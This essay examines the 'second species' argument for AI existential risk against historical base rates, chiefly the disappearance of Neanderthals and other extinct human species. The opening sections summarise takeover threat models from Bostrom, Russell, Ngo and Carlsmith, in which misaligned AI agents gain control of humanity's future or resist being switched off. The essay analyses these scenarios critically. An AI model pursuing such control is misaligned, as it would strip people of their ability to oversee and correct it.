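# Historical base rates for more capable groups displacing their predecessors, and what they imply for advanced AI

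## The argument from past displacements, and how to test it

According to the argument from past displacements, when a more capable group arrived somewhere, the group already there lost its land, lost control of its affairs or died out. Advanced AI would be a more capable group, so humans should expect to fare as those earlier groups did. Advanced AI here means AI systems that match or exceed humans at most of the cognitive work by which humans control their surroundings. Writers on AI risk mostly take their examples from the great apes, and occasionally from the Neanderthals, extinct relatives of modern humans. The same pattern might also cover farmers who moved into the lands of foragers, or Europeans who conquered territory overseas.

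The reasoning is easy to state and awkward to check, because the best-known versions offer one or two vivid examples and no count.

### The published versions

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) attributed humans' dominant position to their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. He argued that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. He saw one advantage for humans, which is that they make the first move.

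A year later, in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom used chimpanzees as his example instead, saying they were about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound. He mentioned Neanderthals only once, in a rhetorical question about the proposal to simply switch off a dangerous machine. He asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had flicked the off switch on humanity, since they "certainly had reasons". His answer was that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

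In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. He calls this the "gorilla problem". In the passage, which is reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise, around ten million years ago, to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell posed this as a question rather than a forecast, but he is less guarded in a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022). There he argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they must then retain power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He also describes a mechanism that has no counterpart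 in the gorilla story, in which people give a highly competent machine a fixed but imperfectly specified objective and the machine pursues it anyway.

The name "second species argument" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks. If AIs outdo people at the tasks by which people maintain control, and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thought the statement too vague as it stood and broke it into four premises. Without a concerted effort at prevention, he claimed, there is a significant chance that all four hold:

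1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, which means that they aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards and trade off against what humans want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo wrote that premise 4 depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how their deployment is constrained and how well humans cooperate politically. He was most confident in premise 1, then 4, then 3, then 2, with each conditional on the premises before it.

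Past encounters are evidence about premise 4, that a more capable agent with conflicting goals ends up in charge. They provide almost no evidence about whether anyone will build such an agent. A count of encounters also takes the equivalents of premises 2 and 3 for granted, because the historical newcomers all arrived with goals of their own. Even a very high historical rate would therefore support only part of the argument. If premise 4 has a probability of 95 per cent and the other three have 70 per cent each (invented figures, each conditional on the premises before it), the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 33 per cent.

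Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument. His essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) opens with one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary." He called this "very far from airtight logic" but kept it as an intuition pump, a device that prompts a judgement without proving it, for occasions when he has two sentences to explain AI risk. He also complained that the story of conflict between species leaves out most of what can happen when species meet, and his first example was a filmmaker who befriended an octopus. His more rigorous argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), has six premises about catastrophe by 2070, none of which generalises from the fate of other species. They cover such matters as whether powerful AI agents become feasible,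 whether people have strong incentives to build them and how hard it is to align them.

### An illustration or a frequency

These versions put the past to two different uses, and readers easily slide from one to the other.

One use of past cases is to illustrate a possibility. People decide what happens to gorillas even though gorillas are much stronger, so strength does not guarantee control, and one species can end up at the mercy of another. A single true example is enough to show this, and cases that went differently don't refute it. Carlsmith's two sentences and Bostrom's jab about the off switch both work this way.

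The other use is a claim about frequency, that more capable newcomers usually, or nearly always, displace whoever was there before. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), from AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI's future, states the inference explicitly. It argues that humans prevail over other animals in conflicts over land because of their superior cognitive ability, and that *therefore* humans will lose control over the future if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours. An older version that AI Impacts published, with a note crediting a January 2019 blog post by Ngo, has "we should expect" in place of "therefore" and makes an exception for reliable and feasible ways of preventing the outcome. The "therefore" needs a general rule connecting capability with control, but humans' treatment of other animals is only one instance of that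 rule, or at best a set of cases that all have the same dominant party.

Ngo separated how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it, and borrowed an analogy from Russell. Suppose a message from space announces that aliens will land within the century. The message may be a hoax and the aliens may be friendly, but humanity should plainly put a lot of effort into making the landing go well. The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof before acting. But Ngo also thought it misleading to claim that AI safety would remain a major priority if the probability of catastrophe were much less than 1 per cent. The probability therefore matters even to someone who already takes the argument seriously, and the historical record is one of the few sources for estimating it.

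### Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

A claim about how often something happens requires a count of similar past cases. Suppose a builder promises to finish a new kitchen in six weeks. The owners can study the plan and find that the cupboards are in stock, the plumber is free and no walls need to move. Or they can ask about the builder's last twenty kitchens and learn that fifteen ran at least a month late. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a rate. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that class, which for these long delays is 75 per cent. Forecasting from the record of similar jobs, rather than from the details of this one, is called taking the outside view. A neighbour's story about a kitchen that took a year is an illustration. It shows that a kitchen can take that long, but not how often one does.

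An argument that begins with gorillas, chimpanzees and Neanderthals starts from three groups that lost, then asks whether the winners were more capable. Let *C* be the arrival of a more capable group and *D* the displacement of the earlier one. A forecast needs P(*D* | *C*), the share of such arrivals that end in displacement. A collection of famous displacements gives something closer to P(*C* | *D*), the share of displacements in which the newcomer was more capable. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that 30 of 100 arrivals of more capable groups end in displacement, and that less capable newcomers never displace anyone. Then P(*C* | *D*) is 100 per cent and P(*D* | *C*) is 30 per cent. Someone who looked only at the displacements would find a more capable newcomer every time, and might well conclude that more capable groups always displace their predecessors.

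The answer also depends on the choice of class, since kitchen renovations in old houses may run later than kitchen renovations in general. This problem is much worse when the cases are species and peoples.

### What "more capable" has to mean

Russell defined power, within the standard approach to AI, as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. The definition suits his purpose, but it would be useless for sorting historical cases. A group that can achieve its objectives whatever others do will prevail over them by definition, so the base rate would be 100 per cent regardless of the historical evidence.

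Which group was more capable must be judged on evidence other than who won. The more capable group is the one better able, at the time of contact, to obtain resources or win conflicts. Evidence for this can come from its tools and weapons, food supply, numbers, organisation or resistance to the diseases in circulation. These are all specific to a time and place, and several can reverse within a few generations. None of them measures the innate worth or ability of any living people.

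Intelligence alone is not an adequate measure of capability here, as the objections that AI Impacts lists to its own version of the argument show. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is not clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. An obvious reason is that the two want few of the same things. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. And human dominance may owe less to individual brains than to communication and the storing of knowledge in culture and artefacts. This last objection is the serious one, because if it is right, the great apes lost out to accumulated culture and large-scale cooperation, and "smarter beats less smart" misdescribes even the main example used to support the argument. The version of the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* partly answers this objection by attributing human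 dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities".

Russell raised a related problem with comparing AI to humans. He thought a single scale of intelligence "completely inapplicable" because skills vary so much from one system to another, and he expected no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. Human groups also have uneven strengths. One group may have better weapons but a worse food supply than another, so for some encounters "more capable" should be coded as "unclear".

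### What can happen to the earlier group

"Lost out" covers very different fates, and a rate means little until it is clear which of them it counts. There are five broad possibilities:

- Extinction: the group ends and leaves no descendants.
- Absorption: the group ends as a separate population, while its descendants live on in the later one.
- Loss of control: the group survives but no longer decides its own future.
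- Coexistence: both groups persist, and the earlier one suffers no lasting loss of territory, resources or control.
- Defeat of the newcomer: the later group withdraws, dies out or disappears into the population it found.

Displacement is the wider term, for any lasting loss of territory, resources or control by an earlier group after a later one arrives. It includes extinction, absorption and loss of control, as well as milder losses, such as when a people gives up its best land but still governs itself on the rest. The rate of displacement can therefore never be lower than the rate of extinction, and it may be much higher, so quoting the displacement rate as the extinction rate can make the record look worse than it is.

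The published arguments mostly conclude with humans losing control. Russell describes gorillas as being in this position, and loss of control is Ngo's fourth premise. Some people favor absorption instead. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called a "merge" of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario" because he expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict. AI Impacts' version of the argument also claims that once humans lose control "the future will lose most of its value". Counting past encounters cannot establish this, because it depends on what the new controllers want and on what one thinks is valuable.

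### Five questions for each case

We can use a past encounter as evidence for the frequency claim once we have answered five questions about it, or at least know which ones remain unanswered.

1. Who was more capable, on evidence other than the outcome? Without this the case is circular.
2. What happened to the earlier group? The answer can change with the date of the observation, since two groups may share a region for thousands of years before one of them vanishes.
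3. By what mechanism? Killing, competition for food, infection, intermarriage and the loss of habitat can all empty a territory of its first occupants, but they need not carry over equally well to a contest with machines.
4. How long did it take? A loss spread over hundreds of generations leaves the earlier group time to adapt, and one that takes a decade does not.
5. Did greater capability cause it?

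The fifth and hardest question is whether the earlier group would have avoided displacement if the newcomers had arrived without their advantage. More capable newcomers may arrive just as a population is failing for other reasons, so capability and displacement can occur together without one causing the other. Even where the newcomers' advantage did cause the displacement, that advantage may not have been intelligence. Ngo made a similar point about humans as a whole, attributing their success partly to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" that a clever machine might or might not share. In his remark about the Neanderthals, Bostrom assumes that they lost to an adversary that out-planned them, but small numbers, a changing climate or bad luck might have caused their extinction instead.

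## Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals, whom writers on AI risk cite as a precedent, closely resembled the modern humans who replaced them. They lived in small bands, made stone tools, hunted large animals and had children with modern humans. After several hundred thousand years in Eurasia, they vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Researchers broadly agree on this sequence of events but disagree about the cause, and several of the leading explanations do not depend on modern humans having been better at anything.

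### What bones, tools and genes show

Neanderthals emerged around 400,000 years ago and lived from Iberia to the Altai mountains of southern Siberia. There were never many of them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, cite an estimate of 5,000 to 70,000 people in total, living in small groups that had little contact with one another. Genetic studies put the effective population at only 3,000 to 3,900. (The effective population is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the head count.)

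The Neanderthals that modern humans met in Europe descended from the survivors of an earlier population contraction. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to their children. Nearly all the late Neanderthals belonged to a single lineage, which began to branch in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago and spread as far as the Caucasus. Most older lineages disappeared, leaving a late population that was genetically very uniform. One set of Neanderthals had therefore replaced others across Europe well before modern humans settled there.

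Tom Higham and colleagues (2014), in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*, estimate that Neanderthals disappeared between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. A 2020 review, *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, argues that some Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago. Very late dates call for caution, though. One bone from Goyet in Belgium has a radiocarbon date of 37,000 to 36,000 years, but Fotiadou and colleagues attribute the late date to varnish on the specimen. Its mitochondrial DNA is identical to that of another individual from the same site who lived 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

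Geneticists usually estimate that Neanderthal DNA makes up around 2 per cent of the genome in people whose ancestors lived outside Africa. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two genetic studies that place most of the interbreeding in a single period, either 50,500 to 43,500 or 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. The evidence of interbreeding comes from regions such as southwestern Asia and eastern Europe, and nobody knows whether it also happened in Iberia. Much of the surviving ancestry may therefore come from Neanderthals who met modern humans early and further east, while the last bands in western Europe may have left few or no descendants.

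### Replacement by luck and migration

In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) used a neutral model, meaning one that assumes neither Neanderthals nor modern humans had any advantage in ability or fitness.

The simulation has two regions. Africa starts full of modern human bands, and Europe together with the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean coast, starts full of Neanderthal bands. Each region has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region takes its territory, regardless of species. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and becomes a candidate to fill the vacancy. The species do not interbreed, and the simulation stops when one of them has died out.

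The modern human share of Europe rises and falls at random. If it falls to zero, another band eventually arrives from Africa and the process starts again, but if it reaches 100 per cent, there are no Neanderthals left to return. The Neanderthals therefore eventually disappear, even if migrants are rare and the bands are evenly matched.

In a neutral model, where neither group has an advantage, one-way migration makes replacement certain given unlimited time, so the test is whether chance could have brought it about fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each size of European population and checked whether the real coexistence was shorter than in 95 per cent of the runs. They took the coexistence to be 12,000 years, within a range of 10,000 to 15,000 years that covers the Levant as well as Europe. For a Europe with room for 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the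 neutral model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

The shorter European overlap makes the test harder to pass. Over 12,000 years, a territory needs to change hands only once every 500 years, but over 5,400 years it must do so about every 225 years, and over 2,600 years about every 108. With 25-year generations, a territory would need an 11 to 23 per cent chance of changing hands in each generation. Kolodny and Feldman cite rates of 2 to 30 per cent among recent traditional societies, although those groups were larger and mostly settled farmers. The required rates fall within that range, so the model still passes, but by a smaller margin than the published test suggests.

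Pure luck is hard to believe as the explanation if the Neanderthal population was large. In a second version of the model, only a neighbouring band can take over an empty territory. In the median run with 100 bands, each territory changed hands 28 times before one species was gone. With 500 bands, which is 25,000 people at 50 to a band, the median was 694 times. For that to happen within 12,000 years, each territory would need a new occupant about every 17 years. The runs varied widely, though, and some were far quicker.

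Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa, although the archaeological record doesn't support this. Modern humans still usually took over if they began with the larger population. When Africa had room for ten times as many bands as Europe, and equal numbers of migrants went each way, Neanderthals took over in only about a tenth of the runs. A species with a larger population can send out more migrants, and its own territory is harder to overrun. This gives the population as a whole an advantage, but a modern human band in the model is no better at anything than a Neanderthal one.

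Even a real difference in ability might not have affected the outcome in populations this small, because random births and deaths outweigh a weak advantage. Kolodny and Feldman put the threshold at a fitness advantage of roughly 0.01 per cent for the whole population, and perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent where only hundreds or thousands of people were in contact. Below that level, they argue, Neanderthals would probably have been replaced even if they had held the advantage. They still think it highly likely that the two groups' physical and genetic differences affected fitness in one direction or the other.

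If modern humans replaced Neanderthals by luck, they should sometimes have become fairly common in a region and then dwindled again, which is very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. Kolodny and Feldman interpret traces of early interbreeding, and the presence of modern humans in the Levant long before their spread into Europe, as hints of this pattern. These are weak evidence about the final encounter, since the later arrivals may have had an advantage that the earlier ones lacked.

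### Absorption

Neanderthals could also have disappeared without dying out, if enough of them had children with modern humans. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated how long this would take. Like Kolodny and Feldman's model, theirs is neutral, but it tracks genes instead of bands.

In the model, Neanderthal tribes have a constant size. At regular intervals, a few modern humans join each tribe and replace an equal number of its members. Everyone then interbreeds freely, with no penalty for mixed parentage, until the genes have mixed. The supply of newcomers never runs out. If newcomers make up a share *m* of the tribe at each cycle, every cycle multiplies the remaining share of Neanderthal gene variants by (1 − *m*), so after *j* cycles the share is (1 − *m*)ʲ. With two newcomers for every 30 adults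 of reproductive age, half the Neanderthal variants are gone after ten cycles.

Amadei and colleagues treat the replacement as nearly complete when 99 per cent of people carry two modern human copies of a given gene, which happens when the Neanderthal share of variants falls to 0.5 per cent. They found that this takes 10,000 to 30,000 years if newcomers arrive every 50, 100 or 150 years and make up 0.8 to 8 per cent of the tribe each time. They chose the span of 10,000 to 30,000 years because they assumed that the two groups interbred wherever they met, throughout their coexistence.

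In Europe the time available was much shorter. Their formula also gives the share of newcomers that a shorter period would require:

| Time available | Cycle every 50 years | Every 100 years | Every 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 years | 9.7% | 18.4% | 26.3% |
| 5,400 years | 4.8% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| 10,000 years | 2.6% | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| 30,000 years | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

Only one of the six figures for the European overlap falls within the range that Amadei and colleagues considered, and that figure combines the longest overlap with the shortest interval between arrivals. The interval cannot be much shorter, because the calculation allows about 48 years for the genes to mix before the next arrival. Dilution within a few thousand years is theoretically possible, but it would require a steady stream of immigrants into every tribe, which is more than the "small-scale" immigration in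 the paper's full title suggests.

The genes of the last Neanderthals are a bigger problem for the dilution explanation. If dilution ended the Neanderthals, most people living in Europe 40,000 years ago should have had a lot of modern human ancestry. But a Neanderthal from about that time, found at Vindija in Croatia, had only around 2 per cent. That is less than a single cycle adds at two newcomers per 30, and less than in a Neanderthal from the Altai who lived some 80,000 years earlier. Late Neanderthals in western Europe had also been isolated from modern humans and from other Neanderthals for tens of thousands of years.

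Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that these data appear to conflict with their model. They suggest that barriers kept some communities apart, so the remains we recognise as late Neanderthals come from the rare tribes that had not mixed. This could be true, since a thoroughly mixed person would not look like a Neanderthal. But it also means that the fossils most able to refute the model no longer count against it. Amadei and colleagues do not offer dilution as the only explanation, and it looks like only a partial cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance from Europe, stronger in some regions than others.

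### Too few to last

Vaesen and colleagues went further than the neutral models by leaving modern humans out. They took a computer program that conservation biologists use to judge whether an endangered species will survive, and ran each simulation for 10,000 years. They gave the simulated Neanderthals birth and death rates typical of recent hunter-gatherers, which made them as good at surviving as modern humans. Their small numbers threatened them in three ways.

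When Vaesen and colleagues modelled inbreeding using the levels of harmful genes found in people today, it put a population at risk only if the population began with 50 individuals. They judged it unlikely that inbreeding alone ended the Neanderthals. But they also cite an estimate that inbreeding left Neanderthals at least 40 per cent less fit than modern humans, so its effects may have been worse than they assumed. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* (2019) interprets unusual bones from a group in northern Spain as a sign that inbreeding contributed to the extinction.

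Difficulty in finding a mate mattered much more. When a population reproduces more slowly because it is sparse, biologists call this an Allee effect. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a year is *p* × *N* / (*N* + *A*), where *p* is the share in a population with no shortage of mates, *N* is the number of people and *A* is the strength of the effect. Vaesen and colleagues set *p* at 0.33, or one birth every three years. In their runs, extinction became certain for a population of 1,000 when *A* reached 301, which lowers the share to 0.25, or one birth every four years. Recent hunter-gatherers have intervals of between 2.3 and 5.4 years, so extinction in the model does not require an unusually low birth rate.

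The remaining threat was chance, because a run of bad years or a generation with too many boys can wipe out a small population. At an average interval of 3.6 years, the same population of 1,000 sometimes died out and sometimes survived.

Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, found that a similarly small change could drive a much larger population to extinction. They simulated a constant population of 70,000 Neanderthals, then lowered the fertility of the youngest mothers. A lasting fall of 2.7 per cent brought the population below 5,000, their threshold for extinction, in about 10,000 years. A fall of 5 per cent took about 6,000 years, and one of 8 per cent about 4,000.

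These models show that Neanderthals were fragile, but they don't explain why Neanderthals died out when they did. The effective population had been tiny for more than 300,000 years, so it is odd that this became fatal just as modern humans arrived. No one has measured *A* for Neanderthals either, so the case for mate shortage rests on the required birth intervals being ordinary. And in a population that is only just replacing itself, any permanent fall in births will lead to extinction unless something offsets it. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern human bands may have settled between Neanderthal bands and cut them off from each other, which would have made mates harder to find even without competition for food.

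### Climate and competition

Climate change could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without modern humans or bad luck. In *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025) used 123 Neanderthal sites and a climate simulation to map where Neanderthals could have lived before modern humans settled Europe. Highly suitable land grew from 2.2 per cent of the study area at the start to 3.5 per cent in the period from 64,000 to 51,000 years ago, so habitat loss cannot explain a decline in those years. But the study stops about 10,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared. Shao and colleagues simulated the later period in Iberia and found that Neanderthals lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining, probably because of an intense cold phase, when modern humans arrived.

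Competition models start from the principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two species with the same needs cannot coexist indefinitely in the same place. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) points out that competitors can coexist under some conditions, depending on how much food there is and how far their needs differ. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two groups used similar environments. The Neanderthal range in southwestern Europe shrank southwards while modern humans were expanding, even though the area with suitable conditions had not shrunk, so Banks and colleagues inferred that competition was responsible.

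In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving through a changing ice-age landscape, eating the same food and occasionally interbreeding. He switched the possible causes of extinction on and off to compare their effects. In the simulations, abrupt climate change had only regional importance, mostly in northern Europe, and interbreeding played a minor part. A realistic extinction occurred only when modern humans were "considerably more effective" at exploiting scarce food, according to the preprint's abstract, which the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020) reproduces. Timmermann did not identify what made them more effective, but he mentioned better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates as possibilities, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Computer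 Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020).

If a modeller assumes that one group is better at getting food, the other group will starve in the model, and Vaesen and colleagues made roughly this criticism of earlier competition models. Timmermann's result is stronger because he also reports what happened without the advantage. Still, it shows what his equations need to match the record, and Kolodny and Feldman matched the timing with no advantage. In Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, the palaeontologist Clive Finlayson objected to a different step in the reasoning. He called competition "the default argument" and responded "Why? Show it!" to researchers who fall back on it when they find no sign of a climatic or volcanic cause.

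Modern humans' advantage need not have been cognitive. The competition hypotheses that Amadei and colleagues cite include *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), by William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki. Feldman also co-wrote the later neutral model paper with Kolodny, in which they accept that cultural differences, alone or combined with differences in population size, could have given modern humans a decisive advantage.

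### Signs of better tools or organisation

The main evidence that modern humans had a cultural advantage comes from European archaeology. While the two groups overlapped, and in the 10,000 years afterwards, population density rose two- to tenfold in many places, people moved into empty regions, art became much more common, and tools became more varied and complex. These changes suggest, but don't prove, that modern humans outclassed the Neanderthals.

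Kolodny and Feldman gave several reasons to hesitate before attributing the replacement to modern humans' more advanced culture, and the timing is the most persuasive. Just before the replacement, the tools that archaeologists associate with the two groups in the Levant are indistinguishable. If modern humans had brought an advanced culture with them, one would expect a clear trail of it from Africa through the Levant to Europe, but there is none. The full set of new practices appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later, so modern humans evidently spread across much of the world without it. Contact between the two groups may have set off the burst of invention, in which case the art and better tools resulted from the encounter and can't explain the replacement.

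This leaves room for advantages that leave little trace in the ground, such as larger networks of allies or a better division of work. Researchers take these seriously. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, mostly academics who study human origins, to score possible causes of the disappearance from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. Small population size came top of all the individual causes by a wide margin:

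| Possible cause | Mean score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantage of modern humans | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Chance fluctuations | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Difficulty finding mates and other Allee effects | 2.74 |
| Economic advantage | 2.63 |
| Technological advantage | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantage | 2.19 |
| Physical advantage | 1.51 |

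Physical build pulls down the average score for competition, because almost none of the researchers think it mattered much. Social advantage scored about as high as climate, and the answers on cognitive advantage covered the whole scale, from 0 to 6. The survey shows that researchers rank superior intelligence near the bottom of the possible causes, not that they have dismissed competition. This matters for an argument that uses Neanderthals as an example of what superior intelligence does.

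Researchers' opinions are less direct evidence than bones. Only 29 per cent of the researchers invited by email replied, and some of the other respondents were recruited through one author's Twitter account. However, answers about the extinction did not correlate with attitudes to social hierarchy or to animals, so the survey gave no support to the suspicion that scholars' politics determine how intelligent they think Neanderthals were.

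### Were modern humans cleverer?

Neanderthal brains were slightly larger than ours on average, and differently shaped. No Neanderthal brain has survived, so researchers work from the inner surface of the skull. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (2018) digitally reshaped maps of modern human brains to fit Neanderthal skulls and measured the resulting regions. It concluded that Neanderthals had a smaller cerebellum than early modern humans. Since the cerebellum contributes to language and memory, it argued that the difference might have given modern humans an advantage.

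In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) examined whether differences of that size are meaningful by applying a similar method to MRI scans of living people from the United States and China. In 9 of the 13 brain regions, these two populations differed more from each other than Neanderthals reportedly did from the modern humans of their time. Scientists do not consider the differences between living populations evolutionarily significant, so Schoenemann and colleagues saw no reason to consider the Neanderthal differences significant either. They calculated that the brain differences would predict a cognitive difference of at most 0.14 standard deviations. At that maximum, if ability followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 per cent of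 the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

The finding removes one argument for a cognitive gap but doesn't rule one out. The volume of a brain region is only weakly related to how well a person thinks, so any cognitive difference predicted from volume will be small, whatever the true difference was. Volume also doesn't measure how the cells connect, how the brain develops in childhood or what a community has taught its members. And because the method stretches a modern human brain to fit a Neanderthal skull, it assumes that Neanderthal brains had a modern arrangement of regions, and would miss a different organisation inside a similar skull.

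Naomichi Ogihara, a co-author of the 2018 study, replied in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*. He agreed that interbreeding played a role but argued that a full explanation must include a gap in intelligence, however minute, because "even a small average difference" could have mattered over many generations. Small advantages can accumulate in this way, but a rough calculation suggests that this one would have had to be fairly large to act alone. For modern humans to go from 1 per cent of Europe's population to 99 per cent in 5,400 years by outbreeding Neanderthals, with no further immigration, they would have needed an advantage of about 4 per cent in every 25-year generation. To do so in 2,600 years, they would have needed about 9 per cent. Nobody knows how much a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in cognitive ability would have affected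 survival or births, but an advantage of several per cent per generation is not minute. A tiny gap in intelligence could still have tilted the outcome if immigration and the Neanderthals' small numbers were the main causes.

### The five questions

1. Who was more capable? Modern humans probably had the numbers, since most estimates make their population much larger. Evidence for better tools at the time of contact is weak, and evidence for greater intelligence is weaker. Better social organisation is plausible but unproven. On anything apart from numbers, the honest coding is "unclear".

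2. What happened to the earlier group? Absorption, since Neanderthals have living descendants. The label fits the species better than it fits every band, since many local groups may have died out completely.

3. By what mechanism? Nobody has settled this. Shrinking numbers, isolation, competition for food and some interbreeding could all have operated at once, in different proportions from one valley to the next. None of the models discussed here depends on modern humans setting out to destroy Neanderthals.

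4. How long did it take? The European overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years comes to roughly 100 to 200 generations. Contact in the Levant began much earlier.

5. Did greater capability cause it? The arrival of modern humans very probably mattered. If Neanderthals had been equally likely to die out at any point in 400,000 years, the chance of their doing so in one particular stretch of 5,400 years would be a little over 1 per cent. (The calculation is crude, because an unstable climate could have moved modern humans into Europe and weakened Neanderthals at the same time.) But an arrival can be fatal without the newcomers being superior. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, taking away every advantage in ability leaves the Neanderthals just as doomed, while in Timmermann's it saves them, and the archaeological record does not yet show which of the two is closer to what happened.

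## The other extinct human species

A popular claim extends well beyond the Neanderthals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to the post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, wrote that "we" had outcompeted, displaced and extinguished every other large-brained social ape since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago. The commenter expected humans to go extinct like *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* or *Homo habilis* if advanced AI became ecologically competitive with us.

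*Homo sapiens* could not have eliminated any of those three, because they all died out before it existed. Our species is around 300,000 years old. *Ardipithecus* lived more than 4 million years ago, and the other two had vanished more than half a million years before *H. sapiens* appeared. If "we" includes our ancestors, *H. habilis* is still a doubtful example, because it may have been one of them, and a species that evolved into its successor was not eliminated.

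The claim can only be true of human species that were still alive in the last 300,000 years or so. Apart from the Neanderthals, there are five main candidates:

| Group | Latest evidence | Overlap with modern humans | Interbreeding with modern humans | Leading explanation of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denisovans (Asia) | A rib 48,000 to 32,000 years old | Yes | Yes, up to about 5% of ancestry in Papuans | Unknown, but partly absorption |
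| *Homo floresiensis* (Flores, Indonesia) | About 50,000 years ago | Unknown; modern humans used the same cave from about 46,000 years ago | Unknown; no DNA | Drought, perhaps with other causes |
| *Homo luzonensis* (Luzon, Philippines) | Fossils at least 50,000 years old | Unknown | Unknown; no DNA | Unknown |
| Late *Homo erectus* (Java) | 117,000 to 107,000 years ago | Probably none; modern humans reached the region about 60,000 years ago | Unknown; no DNA | Climate change |
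| *Homo naledi* (South Africa) | About 335,000 to 236,000 years ago | Both lived in Africa; contact unknown | Unknown; no DNA | Unknown |

The fossils of *H. luzonensis* and *H. naledi* neither support nor refute the claim. The only known *H. luzonensis* fossils are a few teeth and small bones from one cave. They have only a minimum age, and nobody knows how long the species survived afterwards. *H. naledi* left well over a thousand bone fragments, but all come from a single cave system, so they don't show when the species died out elsewhere.

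### Denisovans

Of the five, only the Denisovans definitely met modern humans, as DNA from living people shows. Metcalfe's *Scientists unlock new clues to what a mysterious ancient human ancestor looked like* (2026) reports that Denisovan ancestry occurs mainly in some populations of Southeast Asia and Oceania, with traces in the rest of Asia and none in Africa or Europe. *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function* (2026) cites a maximum of about 5 per cent, in Papuans, which is more than twice the usual Neanderthal share outside Africa. On the definitions used here, the Denisovans were therefore at least partly absorbed.

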